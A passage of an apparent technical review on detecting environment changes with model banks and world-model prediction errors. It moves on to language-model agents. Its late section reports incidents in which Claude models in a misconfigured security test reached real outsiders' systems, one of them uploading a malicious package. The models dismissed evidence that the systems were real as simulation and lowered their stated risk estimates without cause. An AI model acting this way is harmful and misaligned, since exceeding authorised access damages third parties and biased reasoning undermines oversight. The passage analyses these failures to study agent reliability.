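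The $W_{\text{new}}$ test misses smaller errors. If the bank is using $\theta=2$ and the true value moves to 3.5, the normalized squared residual averages 3.25, which is below 4, so $W_{\text{new}}$ tends to fall back to zero. The mean test would have an even chance of detecting this error after three readings. The $W_{\text{new}}$ test is even weaker when the model predicts many quantities. The simulated robot's networks predict 18, and if $\delta$ applies to each of them, an error in only one must exceed seven standard deviations for the score to grow on average.

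Alegre and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 100 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about $10^{-43}$. That figure comes from theorems that assume known distributions, but MBCD uses Gaussian approximations that it learns as it runs, so the real rate could be much higher. To reduce this risk, MBCD starts testing only after a warm-up period, when the networks for the context agree well enough. It would not detect a change during the warm-up, and the new model would be trained on data from both contexts. Alegre and colleagues argue that every method needs a warm-up period, because any method can fail if contexts change arbitrarily fast.

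The main tests of MBCD used Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, under joint faults, headwinds and new target speeds. When a context first appeared, MBCD did about as well as a similar system with a single model, because it had to train new networks. When contexts returned, MBCD identified them and performed nearly optimally, while the single-model system did worse because it had averaged over all of them. In another test, the context changed every 25 steps. After initial training, MBCD collected nearly as much reward as an oracle that had the best policy for every context and was told of each change immediately.

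MBCD never created a separate model for the wind and kept using the default one. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind changed the dynamics too little to matter and reduced reward only slightly in the long run. This was a good result for control, but MBCD failed to detect the wind. The default model also changed, because data from windy periods went into its training set.

### Why an ensemble is not a bank of rivals

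MBCD stores an ensemble of five networks for each context, and the ensemble counts as one candidate. The networks have the same structure and learn from the same context, so they differ mainly through randomness in their training. Their disagreement indicates where the data leave the prediction uncertain. The candidates in a filter bank, by contrast, are conflicting hypotheses about the plant.

Five networks trained only on a dry floor would all predict that a 4 cm command moves the cart about 4 cm. Their predictions depend only on the state and the command, so they still agree when the cart moves 2 cm on oil, and only the residual shows the change. On the ramp the predictions may differ widely even though the plant hasn't changed. Disagreement among the networks is therefore better evidence of poor data coverage than of a changed environment. Weighting the networks by their likelihoods would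 only favor the least wrong of five nearly identical models.

Disagreement can also mislead a planner. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, trained an ensemble of three networks on the same 200 episodes of a simulated robot crossing an arena with fixed and moving obstacles. Adding a penalty for disagreement to the planner's cost function raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. A penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle reduced it to 1%. The correlation between disagreement and collision was only about 0.11, and Wang concludes that the disagreement penalty steered the robot towards places that were predictable but not necessarily safe. Wang limits the finding to partly observed tasks with abrupt costs, and the experiment did not examine how well disagreement detects changes.

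To get models that represent competing hypotheses about the environment, an engineer has to train them on data from different conditions, as MBCD does, or give them different structures, such as one network with an input for the slope of the floor and one without.

### Discarding the data or the model

An agent that detects a change has to decide what to keep. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, compared three responses in DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict a compressed representation of its observations and trains its policy on imagined sequences. DreamerV3 continues to train on past experience stored in a replay buffer, so after a change most of its training data are out of date.

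Yang trained the agent to walk in simulation for 150,000 frames and then made three copies. All three then faced the same permanent change, either doubled gravity or motors at half strength. The first copy simply continued training. For the second, Yang restarted the dynamics model from scratch but kept the policy and the encoder, which compresses observations. For the third, Yang kept the model and discarded all but the latest 10,000 of about 150,000 stored transitions. The table gives the average return, or total reward per episode, over three random seeds.

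| Change | Frames since the change | Continued training | Restarted dynamics model | Discarded old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0 to 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Gravity doubled | 0 to 90,000 | 260 | 351 | 414 |
| Motor strength halved | 0 to 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |
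| Motor strength halved | 0 to 90,000 | 173 | 354 | 404 |

Performance never recovered with continued training. Restarting the model caused a second drop in performance while the new model learned from scratch, but it later nearly caught up with discarding data, and Yang treats the remaining differences of 18 and 27 as a tie. Discarding data was therefore better because it was faster. Yang attributes this to the encoder still being useful, since the change affected how the state evolves but not how observations relate to it.

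In all these comparisons, Yang triggered the response at the true moment of the change. A separate experiment used a detector that ran a CUSUM on the model's loss for predicting the next compressed state. In the three seeds, the detector raised the alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no earlier false alarm. It received one value every 100 frames, so detection took two to ten values. Discarding data at the alarm raised the later return by 203 compared with continued training. Yang reports this experiment only for gravity.

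The detector compares each loss with the previous 100 or so, because the loss also drifts as the agent learns. This prevents false alarms, but the detector will tend to miss a gradual change and can't flag a model that was equally bad from the start. About 10,000 frames after an abrupt change, all the losses being compared come from the new conditions, so if the detector hasn't raised an alarm by then, it probably never will.

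Discarding data was harmful after a milder change. When gravity rose by only 50%, much of the old experience was still valid. The agent that continued training returned to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the agent that discarded data levelled off at about 716.

The evidence is limited to one task and three seeds, all started from the same trained agent. It is also of little use for judging banks, because Yang tested no explicit model bank. The restarted model imitates only MBCD's step of creating a model, without storing the old one. Even a stored model would have had little chance to help, because gravity never returned to normal.

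### When old conditions return

*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) compared an agent that trained on its full history with one that kept only its latest 10,000 transitions, using five seeds. The agent with the short memory had a higher return after motor strength was permanently halved (323 against 177). It had a lower return when the motors alternated between full and half strength every 20,000 frames (290 against 481) and when nothing changed (735 against 936).

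They explain the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose that $n$ readings are available to estimate $\theta$, and that $\theta$ moved by $M$ just before the last $w$ of them. Using only those $w$ readings gives the smaller expected squared error if

$$\left(\frac{n-w}{n}\right)^2 M^2 > \sigma^2\left(\frac1w-\frac1n\right).$$

With 100 readings, 10 of them recent, and a noise variance of 1, discarding the old readings helps only if $\theta$ moved by more than 1/3. The experiments had a similar threshold. In runs with a separate set of trained agents, a short memory raised the return by 68 when motor strength fell to 50% but lowered it by 154 when strength fell to 60%.

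With a different simulated body and with a different learning algorithm, discarding data again hurt performance when old conditions returned. Its benefit after permanent damage was less consistent, and with the other algorithm it was only 8, which is within the noise.

Detecting the change was easier than deciding whether to discard data. A detector based on how strongly the joints responded to commands found the permanent halving one episode later in all five runs, but the rule for discarding data made the better choice in only three of them. The detector worked on completed recordings, so it could also use data from after the decision. An agent in operation doesn't have that later data and usually can't know whether the old conditions will return.

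A bank avoids this decision, because it can store the old model with its data and start a new one. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such methods have to store model components and spend computing time on fitting and comparing them. Simple physical models need much less memory and computation. The small race car that Liao and colleagues built could evaluate at least 15,000 tire models 40 times a second on its onboard graphics processor, but those models differed only in four numbers. As a compromise that uses fewer resources than a bank, a learned agent can keep one model and a varied sample of old data. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, this gave returns of 387 after the permanent change and 484 under alternation, so it matched or beat both of the other memories. When nothing changed, its return was still 120 points lower than with the full history.

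### One adaptable model or several

Some recent work still creates models on demand. The survey describes a common rule in which the prior probability that an observation belongs to an existing model is proportional to the number of observations already assigned to that model. For a new model, the probability is proportional to a fixed constant. With a constant of 1 and 999 earlier observations, a new model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The agent must still decide what a model without any data predicts. That prediction has to be vague, so the agent has to choose how wide to make it, as with a catch-all model.

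In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026), the agent keeps several maps that link abstract states to particular places. It assumes that the active map rarely changes, much as the interacting multiple model filter does for its models. When the expected log-likelihood under the selected map drops below a preset threshold, the agent adds a map. This is a test of absolute fit, and as with RL-CD, someone has to choose the threshold.

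Other systems adapt a single model. *ε-WM* (2026) corrects its world model using the model's prediction errors, and had lower multi-step errors than ten competing models on four datasets. *ARCADE* (2025) keeps a learned representation and resets its uncertainty when it detects a change, so that new data count for more. This let a small quadrotor recover quickly after dropping its payload in flight. *ARCADE* criticizes a rival method that blends models trained in advance, because it can adapt only within the range those models span. Averaging candidates in a filter bank has the same limit.

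A single model can still confuse one set of conditions with another. *LeMémoire* (2026) gives a world model a memory of recent transitions, from which it infers the current dynamics. In one experiment, a simulated agent pushed objects while the dynamics switched every 25 episodes, and the memory was not cleared between switches. The full memory, which still held transitions from previous conditions, improved performance less than a memory limited to the last 50 transitions. A bank with separate data for each set of conditions avoids this mixing if it detects the switch.

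*World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one world model to predict where each policy in a bank would lead, and follows the most promising policy. The ranking usually helps, but all the policies depend on the same model's predictions. If the environment changes, the agent has no rival model whose better predictions could show that the first is wrong.

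## Prediction errors of learned world models as alarms

A bank of learned models can detect a change only if the change affects the models' prediction errors. Reinforcement learning researchers have measured how well a single learned model's errors reveal a change, usually calling this out-of-distribution detection.

### Measuring a detector without choosing a threshold

A detector gives each time step a score, such as the size of the residual, and a high score suggests that something is wrong. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random score from the changed environment is higher than a random score from the normal environment. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

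The other common measure is the false-positive rate at a 95% detection rate. The researcher lowers the threshold until 95% of the scores from the changed environment exceed it, then finds the fraction of normal scores that also exceed it. This fraction is 0 for a perfect detector and about 0.95 for one that does no better than chance.

In the running example, suppose $\theta$ moves from 2 to 2.5 and the score is the residual of the $\theta=2$ filter. The AUROC is only 0.64, and the false-positive rate at 95% detection is 0.87. If the score is instead the average of the last 20 residuals, the AUROC rises to 0.94 and the false-positive rate falls to 0.28. Both measures depend heavily on how many readings go into each score. They also leave out the detection delay, which depends on the threshold the engineer chooses.

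### When a large error is normal

A learned model can make a large error because the environment has changed or because the transition was hard to predict anyway. A walking robot's next state is easy to predict while its foot is in the air and much harder when the foot lands. A Kalman filter with the right model would account for this through $S$, but with a network that uses the same error variance at every step, every landing would look like a possible change in the environment.

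Hard transitions are also unevenly spread over time. A simulated lunar lander falls through empty space before touching the ground, so a model's errors may rise towards the end of a normal run. Many studies introduce a fault partway through a run, label the earlier steps normal and the later ones abnormal, and compare the two. If normal scores rise by one standard deviation between the early and late steps, this comparison gives an AUROC of 0.76 even without a fault.

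Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) introduced a matched-time comparison in *OOD-RL-Bench* to prevent this. For each run with a fault, they produced a matching run without the fault, using the same random seed, and compared the two runs' scores at the same time steps. They tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, using one trained policy. The fault began a third of the way through each run of up to 500 steps.

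One detector measured how quickly neighbouring trajectories moved apart. Its AUROC was 0.90 under the usual comparison but 0.54 with matched timing. When Mittag and colleagues tested it on clean runs with the later steps labelled abnormal, it still scored 0.81. Almost all of its apparent performance came from distinguishing late steps from early ones.

The best of the eight was PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, which fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. PEDM trains several networks to predict a distribution over the next state, draws sample predictions from all of them, and uses the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest sample as its score:

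$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \left\| s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \right\|^2,$$

where $m$ numbers the networks and $k$ the samples. Taking the nearest sample helps when a transition has several normal outcomes, because the observation needs to be close to only one of them.

Despite its high AUROC, PEDM was among the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334. The delay was long because the threshold was the highest score PEDM had produced on held-out clean data. Most scores after a fault were higher than the twin's but still below that threshold.

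### A larger test with a simpler winner

In a later and much larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments: two small control tasks (one of them LunarLander), three walking or running robots, and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and repeated the whole procedure for each policy, including fitting the detectors. They chose the severity of the faults before running any detector, so they couldn't pick faults that favoured a particular method.

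Their own detector, ACTI, tries to separate abnormal transitions from difficult ones. One network predicts the change in state from the current state and the action. A second network works backwards and predicts the previous state from the next state and the same action. If a transition is simply hard to predict, both networks should do badly, so ACTI subtracts one log-likelihood from the other:

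$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

It then standardizes $i_t$ using its mean and standard deviation at the same time step in clean runs, takes the absolute value, and averages the last 20 results.

The table shows results for some of the detectors with matched timing, averaged over four kinds of fault, five severity levels and all six environments. The figures for ACTI-Forward, which is ACTI without the backward network, were calculated from its reported differences from ACTI.

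| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI-Forward | 0.960 | 0.122 | 8.9 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11.1 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 0.150 | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.220 | 12.5 |
| Error of one forward network | 0.911 | 0.240 | 11.8 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.864 | 0.345 | 27.1 |
| Occupancy score | 0.862 | 0.350 | 59.9 |
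| Divergence of neighbouring trajectories | 0.630 | 0.829 | 225.3 |

ACTI had the highest AUROC of the fifteen detectors, not counting ACTI-Forward, which was a control. Its AUROC was 0.041 higher than PEDM's, and it took 1.7 microseconds per transition, compared with 222 for PEDM. The lead was largest for the mildest faults, where ACTI's AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827.

But the backward network, the new idea, didn't help. The differences between ACTI and ACTI-Forward in AUROC and false-positive rate were within the noise, and ACTI-Forward was significantly faster, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. They suggest that comparing each score with scores from clean runs at the same time step may already remove the difficulty the backward network was meant to cancel.

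Three ordinary design choices explain more of the result. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using single scores raised the AUROC by 0.040 at the middle severity but delayed the alarm by about four steps. Calibrating the score separately for each time step added 0.009 and brought the alarm forward by about 16 steps. Giving the networks the action added 0.010 and brought the alarm forward by about six steps. In an early pilot with one policy and no matched timing, the gain from the action had appeared to be 0.09.

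ACTI-Forward is close to a chi-square test on a sliding window, because its raw score is half the normalized squared residual plus a constant that calibration removes. The main difference is that its expected value comes from clean runs instead of theory. Because it takes an absolute value, it also reacts to unusually small errors.

The residual from a single network, which is the difference between its prediction and what happened, again worked better than disagreement within an ensemble.

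The occupancy score measures how far the current state and action are from those in clean runs, without predicting anything. In principle, it could detect that an agent is in unfamiliar states even when every transition is still predictable. Adding it to ACTI did not improve the AUROC and delayed the alarm by almost five steps. However, none of the tested faults produced unfamiliar states with predictable transitions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the score would help in that case.

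### How far the 0.958 extends

Mittag and colleagues repeated the check on clean runs with all fifteen detectors. When they compared early steps with late ones, eight detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to find an anomaly where there was none. This doesn't affect the table, but it casts doubt on many results that other researchers obtained with the usual comparison.

The AUROC of 0.958 covers four faults, mostly in the sensors: noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all the readings, and a stuck actuator. The researchers added the first three to recordings of normal runs, so only the stuck actuator changed what the agent did next. They had also planned to include changed dynamics, but could not control the severity of those changes well enough in every environment.

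Results were more mixed in the tests of changed dynamics. In LunarLander, ACTI's AUROC was 0.81 when every movement became larger by a constant factor and 0.72 when the factor grew gradually over 200 steps. PEDM did about as well, with 0.79 and 0.73. When only the movements after one particular action changed, ACTI scored 0.89 in Breakout against PEDM's 0.60, but no detector exceeded 0.65 in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Delayed observations, which look normal individually, were also difficult to detect, and ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68 in both LunarLander and Breakout.

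The delays in the table were measured with thresholds that allowed alarms on about 5% of clean steps, or around 25 in a clean run of 500. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would "detect" any fault after about 20 steps. ACTI's delay of 11 steps is better than that, but its false alarms are far more frequent than those of the CUSUM with a threshold of 16 in the running example, which averages 43,000 readings between them. An agent that stopped or replaced its model at each alarm would need a much higher threshold than the one in this study, and would have to wait longer for an alarm.

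Calibrating each time step separately is also easier in a simulator, where every run starts in the same way. For a warehouse robot that works all day, step 300 could fall at any point in a task. The robot's engineer could instead calibrate by stage of the task, for example with separate error profiles for driving, lifting and docking.

### Detecting a change without a dynamics model

Some detectors do without predictions. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, use only two numbers for each sensor over a window of ten steps. One is the average reading. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the rest of the window:

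$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and the others, and $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings. An isolation forest, an algorithm that scores a point by how easily random splits separate it from the rest of the data, then judges whether the pair of numbers is unusual. An earlier detector, DEXTER, applied isolation forests to 794 features per window. Training took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

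Aljaafari and colleagues added time-correlated noise to two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and moving an arm to a target. DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of the 24 conditions, possibly because a one-step model can miss a slowly changing sensor error. If the cart's position sensor shifts by 10 cm, a model that predicts each reading from the previous one is wrong only once, since every later reading contains the same error as the one before it, but the average reading stays wrong for as long as the fault lasts.

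The order was reversed for severe physical changes to the arm, such as an added force or a changed response to commands. PEDM reached 0.95 to 0.99 in four of five such tests, while DEEDEE reached 0.65 to 0.72. An engineer who worries about both kinds of fault has good reason to run a window average alongside the residual, since the average takes almost no computation.

All of these figures come from comparing steps before a fault with steps after it in the same run, so drift may have inflated some of them. Without a matched-time test, it is hard to tell whether DEEDEE is better than PEDM at detecting correlated noise.

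### Thresholds on a world model's errors

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses DreamerV3's prediction errors to decide when a robot should start learning again. The world model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards, and a monitor later averages the absolute errors. If the average for either observations or rewards is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the robot resumes training on only data collected after the alarm.

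They tried this on a simulated walking figure with a weakened joint, on a simulated four-legged robot with the actuators in one leg slowed to a third of their speed, and on a real model car. When they moved the car's controller from the simulator to the real track, the observation error rose at once and the car began to drive jerkily and crash. Its driving became stable after about 8 minutes of further training.

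They then put socks on the car's rear wheels. The reward fell by about 20% because the car sometimes spun out in corners, but the average observation error hardly changed. The error for the speed at which the car turned showed a clear peak, but averaging over all the quantities hid it. A catch-all that widens the predictions for every sensor has the same weakness. Separate tests for each sensor would probably have caught the change, but would also have created more chances for a false alarm.

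Domberg and Schildbach report neither an AUROC nor a false-alarm rate. The car made 20 decisions a second, so if its prediction errors were independent and Gaussian, a limit of three standard deviations would give a false alarm about every 19 seconds. The real rate could be quite different because successive 15-step forecasts overlap, so their errors are similar. The experiments show that a robot can use its own prediction errors to start useful retraining, but they don't show how often it would retrain unnecessarily.

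Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, wanted to avoid choosing a threshold at all, because that requires some idea of how large a change will be. Their method uses DreamerV2, an earlier version of the same agent. Let $z$ be the model's compressed state, $h$ its memory of the past, $x$ the new image, and $h_0$ an empty memory. The detector raises an alarm when

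$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)\big] > \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)\big],$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The left side measures how far the new image moves the model from what its memory led it to expect. The right side measures how much the image helps a model that has no memory. In a familiar environment, memory predicts the next state well, so the left side is small. A strange image makes the left side grow, and it may also make the right side shrink or even become negative, which always triggers an alarm because a divergence can't be negative.

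The new method's false-positive rate was at most 1% in unchanged environments. A rival method that applies a CUSUM to an ensemble's prediction errors had rates of 17% to 43% on four Atari games, even after tuning. The new method's AUROC was at least 0.99 for some changes, such as making the cars invisible in the game Freeway. But it was only 0.51, about the same as guessing, when the researchers changed the damping in a four-legged robot's joints. Because the new method has no threshold to set, engineers also can't choose between fewer false alarms and faster detection.

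Another weakness was that the detector raised alarms in normal states that were unfamiliar to the agent. In a small grid world, the agent had learned to walk from the left side to a goal on the right, so its model had little training data from the other direction. When Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal, the detector also flagged ordinary views that the agent had rarely encountered, and its accuracy was 0.49. Training the agent from both sides of the map raised the accuracy to 0.91. The alarms on ordinary views correctly indicated that the model predicted poorly there, as an alarm on the cart's ramp would, but they weren't evidence that the environment had changed.

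### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking errors on held-out data. If the error on new, anomaly-free data is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, a threshold at the 95th percentile limits false alarms to about 5%, whatever the distribution of the errors. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim a different guarantee, that their detector finds at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the anomalies.

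Prashant and colleagues train five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct the next state given the previous one. Their detector flags a transition as abnormal if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold. They set this threshold at the $\delta$ quantile of the errors in the training environment, so for $\delta=0.05$ about 95% of clean errors exceed it. If the five errors were independent, 77% of clean transitions would raise an alarm. They acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate.

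The detection guarantee also needs the assumption that a change makes errors at least as large as before. The calibration data are all clean, so conformal calibration can support a guarantee about false alarms but can't show how large the errors will be after an unknown change. A jammed wheel, for example, could make a robot's next state easier to reconstruct, which would reduce the error. Even if the assumption holds, requiring all five networks to agree can lower the detection rate.

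The detector's ranking of transitions is still useful. For changed physical parameters and disturbed actions, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 in four simulated environments, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. Its advantage was largest in LunarLander (0.76 against 0.65) and small for a four-legged robot (0.81 against 0.80).

### From one residual to a bank

None of these studies tested a bank of rival models. PEDM's networks, like ACTI's, all learn from the same normal data, so they are not rivals. An early method, RL-CD, did use a bank. Domberg and Schildbach's earlier paper, *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), credits its builders, da Silva and colleagues, with first using prediction errors to detect a changed environment in model-based reinforcement learning.

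The single-model results suggest that a bank of learned models doesn't need an elaborate test for rejecting all its candidates. Each model already produces a residual, and averaging its normalized square over a short window does about as well as any method in the largest comparison. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* also accumulates evidence, using a CUSUM. The residual's expected size should be estimated from held-out runs, separately for easy and difficult stages of the task.

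Transitions that are hard to predict may cause fewer problems when choosing among candidates than when rejecting them all. If a foot landing lowers every candidate's log-likelihood by the same amount, the drop would cancel when the candidates are compared, preventing a false switch. The same cancellation usually hides a poor absolute fit. ACTI's backward network was meant to produce a similar cancellation from a single condition, but it added nothing once the scores were calibrated. Models of different conditions might do better because they make different predictions about the same next state, but the transitions they predict poorly will also differ, so the cancellation won't be complete.

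False alarms could do more harm to a learned bank than to a single monitor. If a bank creates a new model whenever the old ones seem to fail, a false alarm splits the data for one condition between two models. Both then learn from less data and become near-duplicates. With alarms on 5% of clean steps, a bank would soon fill up with these duplicates unless it had a far higher threshold or a rule for merging models.

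A direct test would train a bank of models on several conditions, such as a dry and an oily floor, and then run it on those conditions and on one absent from training, such as a slope. Matched runs without a change in condition would show how often the bank switched or rejected its models when it shouldn't have. Comparing the bank with ACTI-Forward on a single model would then show whether the additional models improve detection or only help to identify the condition afterwards.

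## Language-model agents whose environment model is implicit

A language-model agent usually has no separate environment model, so it produces no residual that a bank or a monitor could test. Its assumptions about its environment appear only in what it writes and does. Four incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in 2026 show how long an agent can keep a wrong assumption despite contrary evidence.

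*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes incidents that each began as a test in which a Claude model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional company's computers. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left a connection open, and the models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic found that the models were reckless and tended to ignore or misread signs that the internet was real, which it calls biased reasoning. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

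In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. After finding many real internet domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment." Anthropic later showed each tool output from the run separately to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it didn't address whether the evidence was real.

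A second model did investigate, using about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) to test whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Fresh copies of the model read 66% of the same evidence as real, compared with 31% in the original run. In the original run, the model later recognized a real company's name and stopped, but it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns that Anthropic started from that point.

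Later models did better in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But models that called this environment simulated were right, so the test can't measure how often the newer models would recognize a real environment.

### Two candidates, "simulated" and "real"

Nobody ran a filter bank in these tests, but Bayes' rule shows how the evidence should have changed the agent's belief. Suppose the agent starts 99% sure that its environment is simulated. That is reasonable, because the prompt says so and, as Anthropic notes, many of the training environments are simulations. The agent then makes five independent observations, each three times as likely if the environment is real as if it is simulated. The odds that the environment is real rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of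 about 71%.

Evidence can fail to change the agent's belief for two reasons. If the agent thinks a good simulation would look identical to the real environment, each likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of "real" stays at 1%. If the agent gives "real" a starting probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, which is why filter banks use probability floors.

Mythos 5 often reasoned as if a simulation could produce anything. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. Observations can't rule out a perfect replica, but an agent that takes this possibility seriously should make it a separate candidate with its own starting probability. That probability should be much lower than an ordinary simulation's, because a replica of the whole internet is far harder to build than an ordinary test network. In the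 table, each observation is equally probable under real systems and a perfect replica, and three times as probable under either as under an ordinary simulation.

| Candidate | Starting probability | After five observations | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 98.9% | 27% | 0% |
| Perfect replica | 0.1% | 7% | 9% |
| Real | 1% | 66% | 91% |

The agent goes wrong if it transfers the whole 98.9% to the replica once the ordinary simulation no longer fits.

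Mythos 5's stated beliefs also changed without evidence. Anthropic asked the model for the probability that its target was real, and the model answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. Under Bayes' rule, that drop requires evidence that is 2.6 to 5.2 times more likely if the target is simulated than if it is real, and the second question contained no such evidence. Anthropic also paused the run at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to its plan and had fallen to about 15% by its 250th action.

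The test network was simulated, so the model's assumption was correct at first. It became wrong at about the 30th of 1,881 actions, when the model reached the internet. Observations from inside the test network are weak evidence about the systems outside it, so a bank of models would need a separate probability for each system, or a chance of switching between models whenever the agent enters a new network.

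### Do agents notice changed tools and altered environments?

The incidents involve few runs and unusual tasks. Several experiments have measured how agents respond to more ordinary changes.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and inserted a single fault into most of the 1,920 runs. Some faults produced an error message. Others returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message but in only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the tool worked.

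Given this last figure, a report of a problem is about 2.2 times as likely after a wrong value as after a correct one. If one result in a hundred is wrong, a report raises the probability of an error from 1% to only 2.2%. Asking two of the models to check every result didn't help. The true detection rate may be higher, because an agent that noticed the error but didn't mention it counted as a miss. Stronger models might also do better than these six.

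An agent may not respond usefully even to an error message. *Hell or High Water* (2025) reported that agents could not reliably find a backup plan after receiving a message that a function was unavailable. In an example from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a tool returned a message that a setting had changed. A model trained by reinforcement learning updated the setting, while a model trained to imitate examples ignored the message.

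Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested changes that break a plan without making the task impossible. They started from successful runs of command-line tasks and had a language model identify an assumption that each run relied on. They then altered the environment to make that assumption false, for example by making a folder read-only, but kept the instructions the same. On 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5, the best model on the original tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Because the researchers selected changes that would defeat the original plan, these figures don't show how often real software updates cause failures.

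When the instructions disclosed the change, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, so much of the difficulty lay in discovering and diagnosing the change during the task. A language model that judged the runs found that GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognized the change in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its plan in 77.5% and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1%. A diagnosis would probably have helped Grok 4.20 more than an alarm alone.

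Agents also often ignore helpful surprises. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the agents' environments. In one set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In a set of everyday tasks with simulated apps, over 90% of runs showed the agent a description of a command that would return the solution, but fewer than 7% used the command. The researchers attribute this to a lack of curiosity, although an agent might avoid a ready-made solution because using it looks like cheating.

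More reasoning helps in some of these experiments but not in others. It raised the share of runs in which one model used the planted solution from 11% to 37%. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, but Kimi-2.6 did best with a medium amount. In Kraishan's experiment, the share of faults detected was 9.3 percentage points lower for reasoning models than for similar models without extended reasoning. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but completed the task no more often.

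Training on altered environments seems more promising. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, either on ordinary tasks alone or on a mixture of ordinary and altered tasks. The mixture raised success on new altered tasks from 11.1% to 29.5% without reducing success on ordinary tasks.

### Explicit candidates for individual facts

To use a filter bank here, an engineer would first have to list the candidate environment models, and "simulated" and "real" would not be enough. Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another of the incidents, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to an unrelated company. A bank with only "simulated" and "real" could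 have identified the company as real and still missed the model's error about permission.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents don't update a predictive model as they interact, but only change how they sample from a fixed distribution. An engineer can keep explicit beliefs outside the language model, however. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, built such a system for agents that rely on stored facts, such as which paths are open in a simulated world. For each fact, it tracks the probability $q$ that the fact is no longer true. Without new evidence for $\Delta$ steps, this becomes

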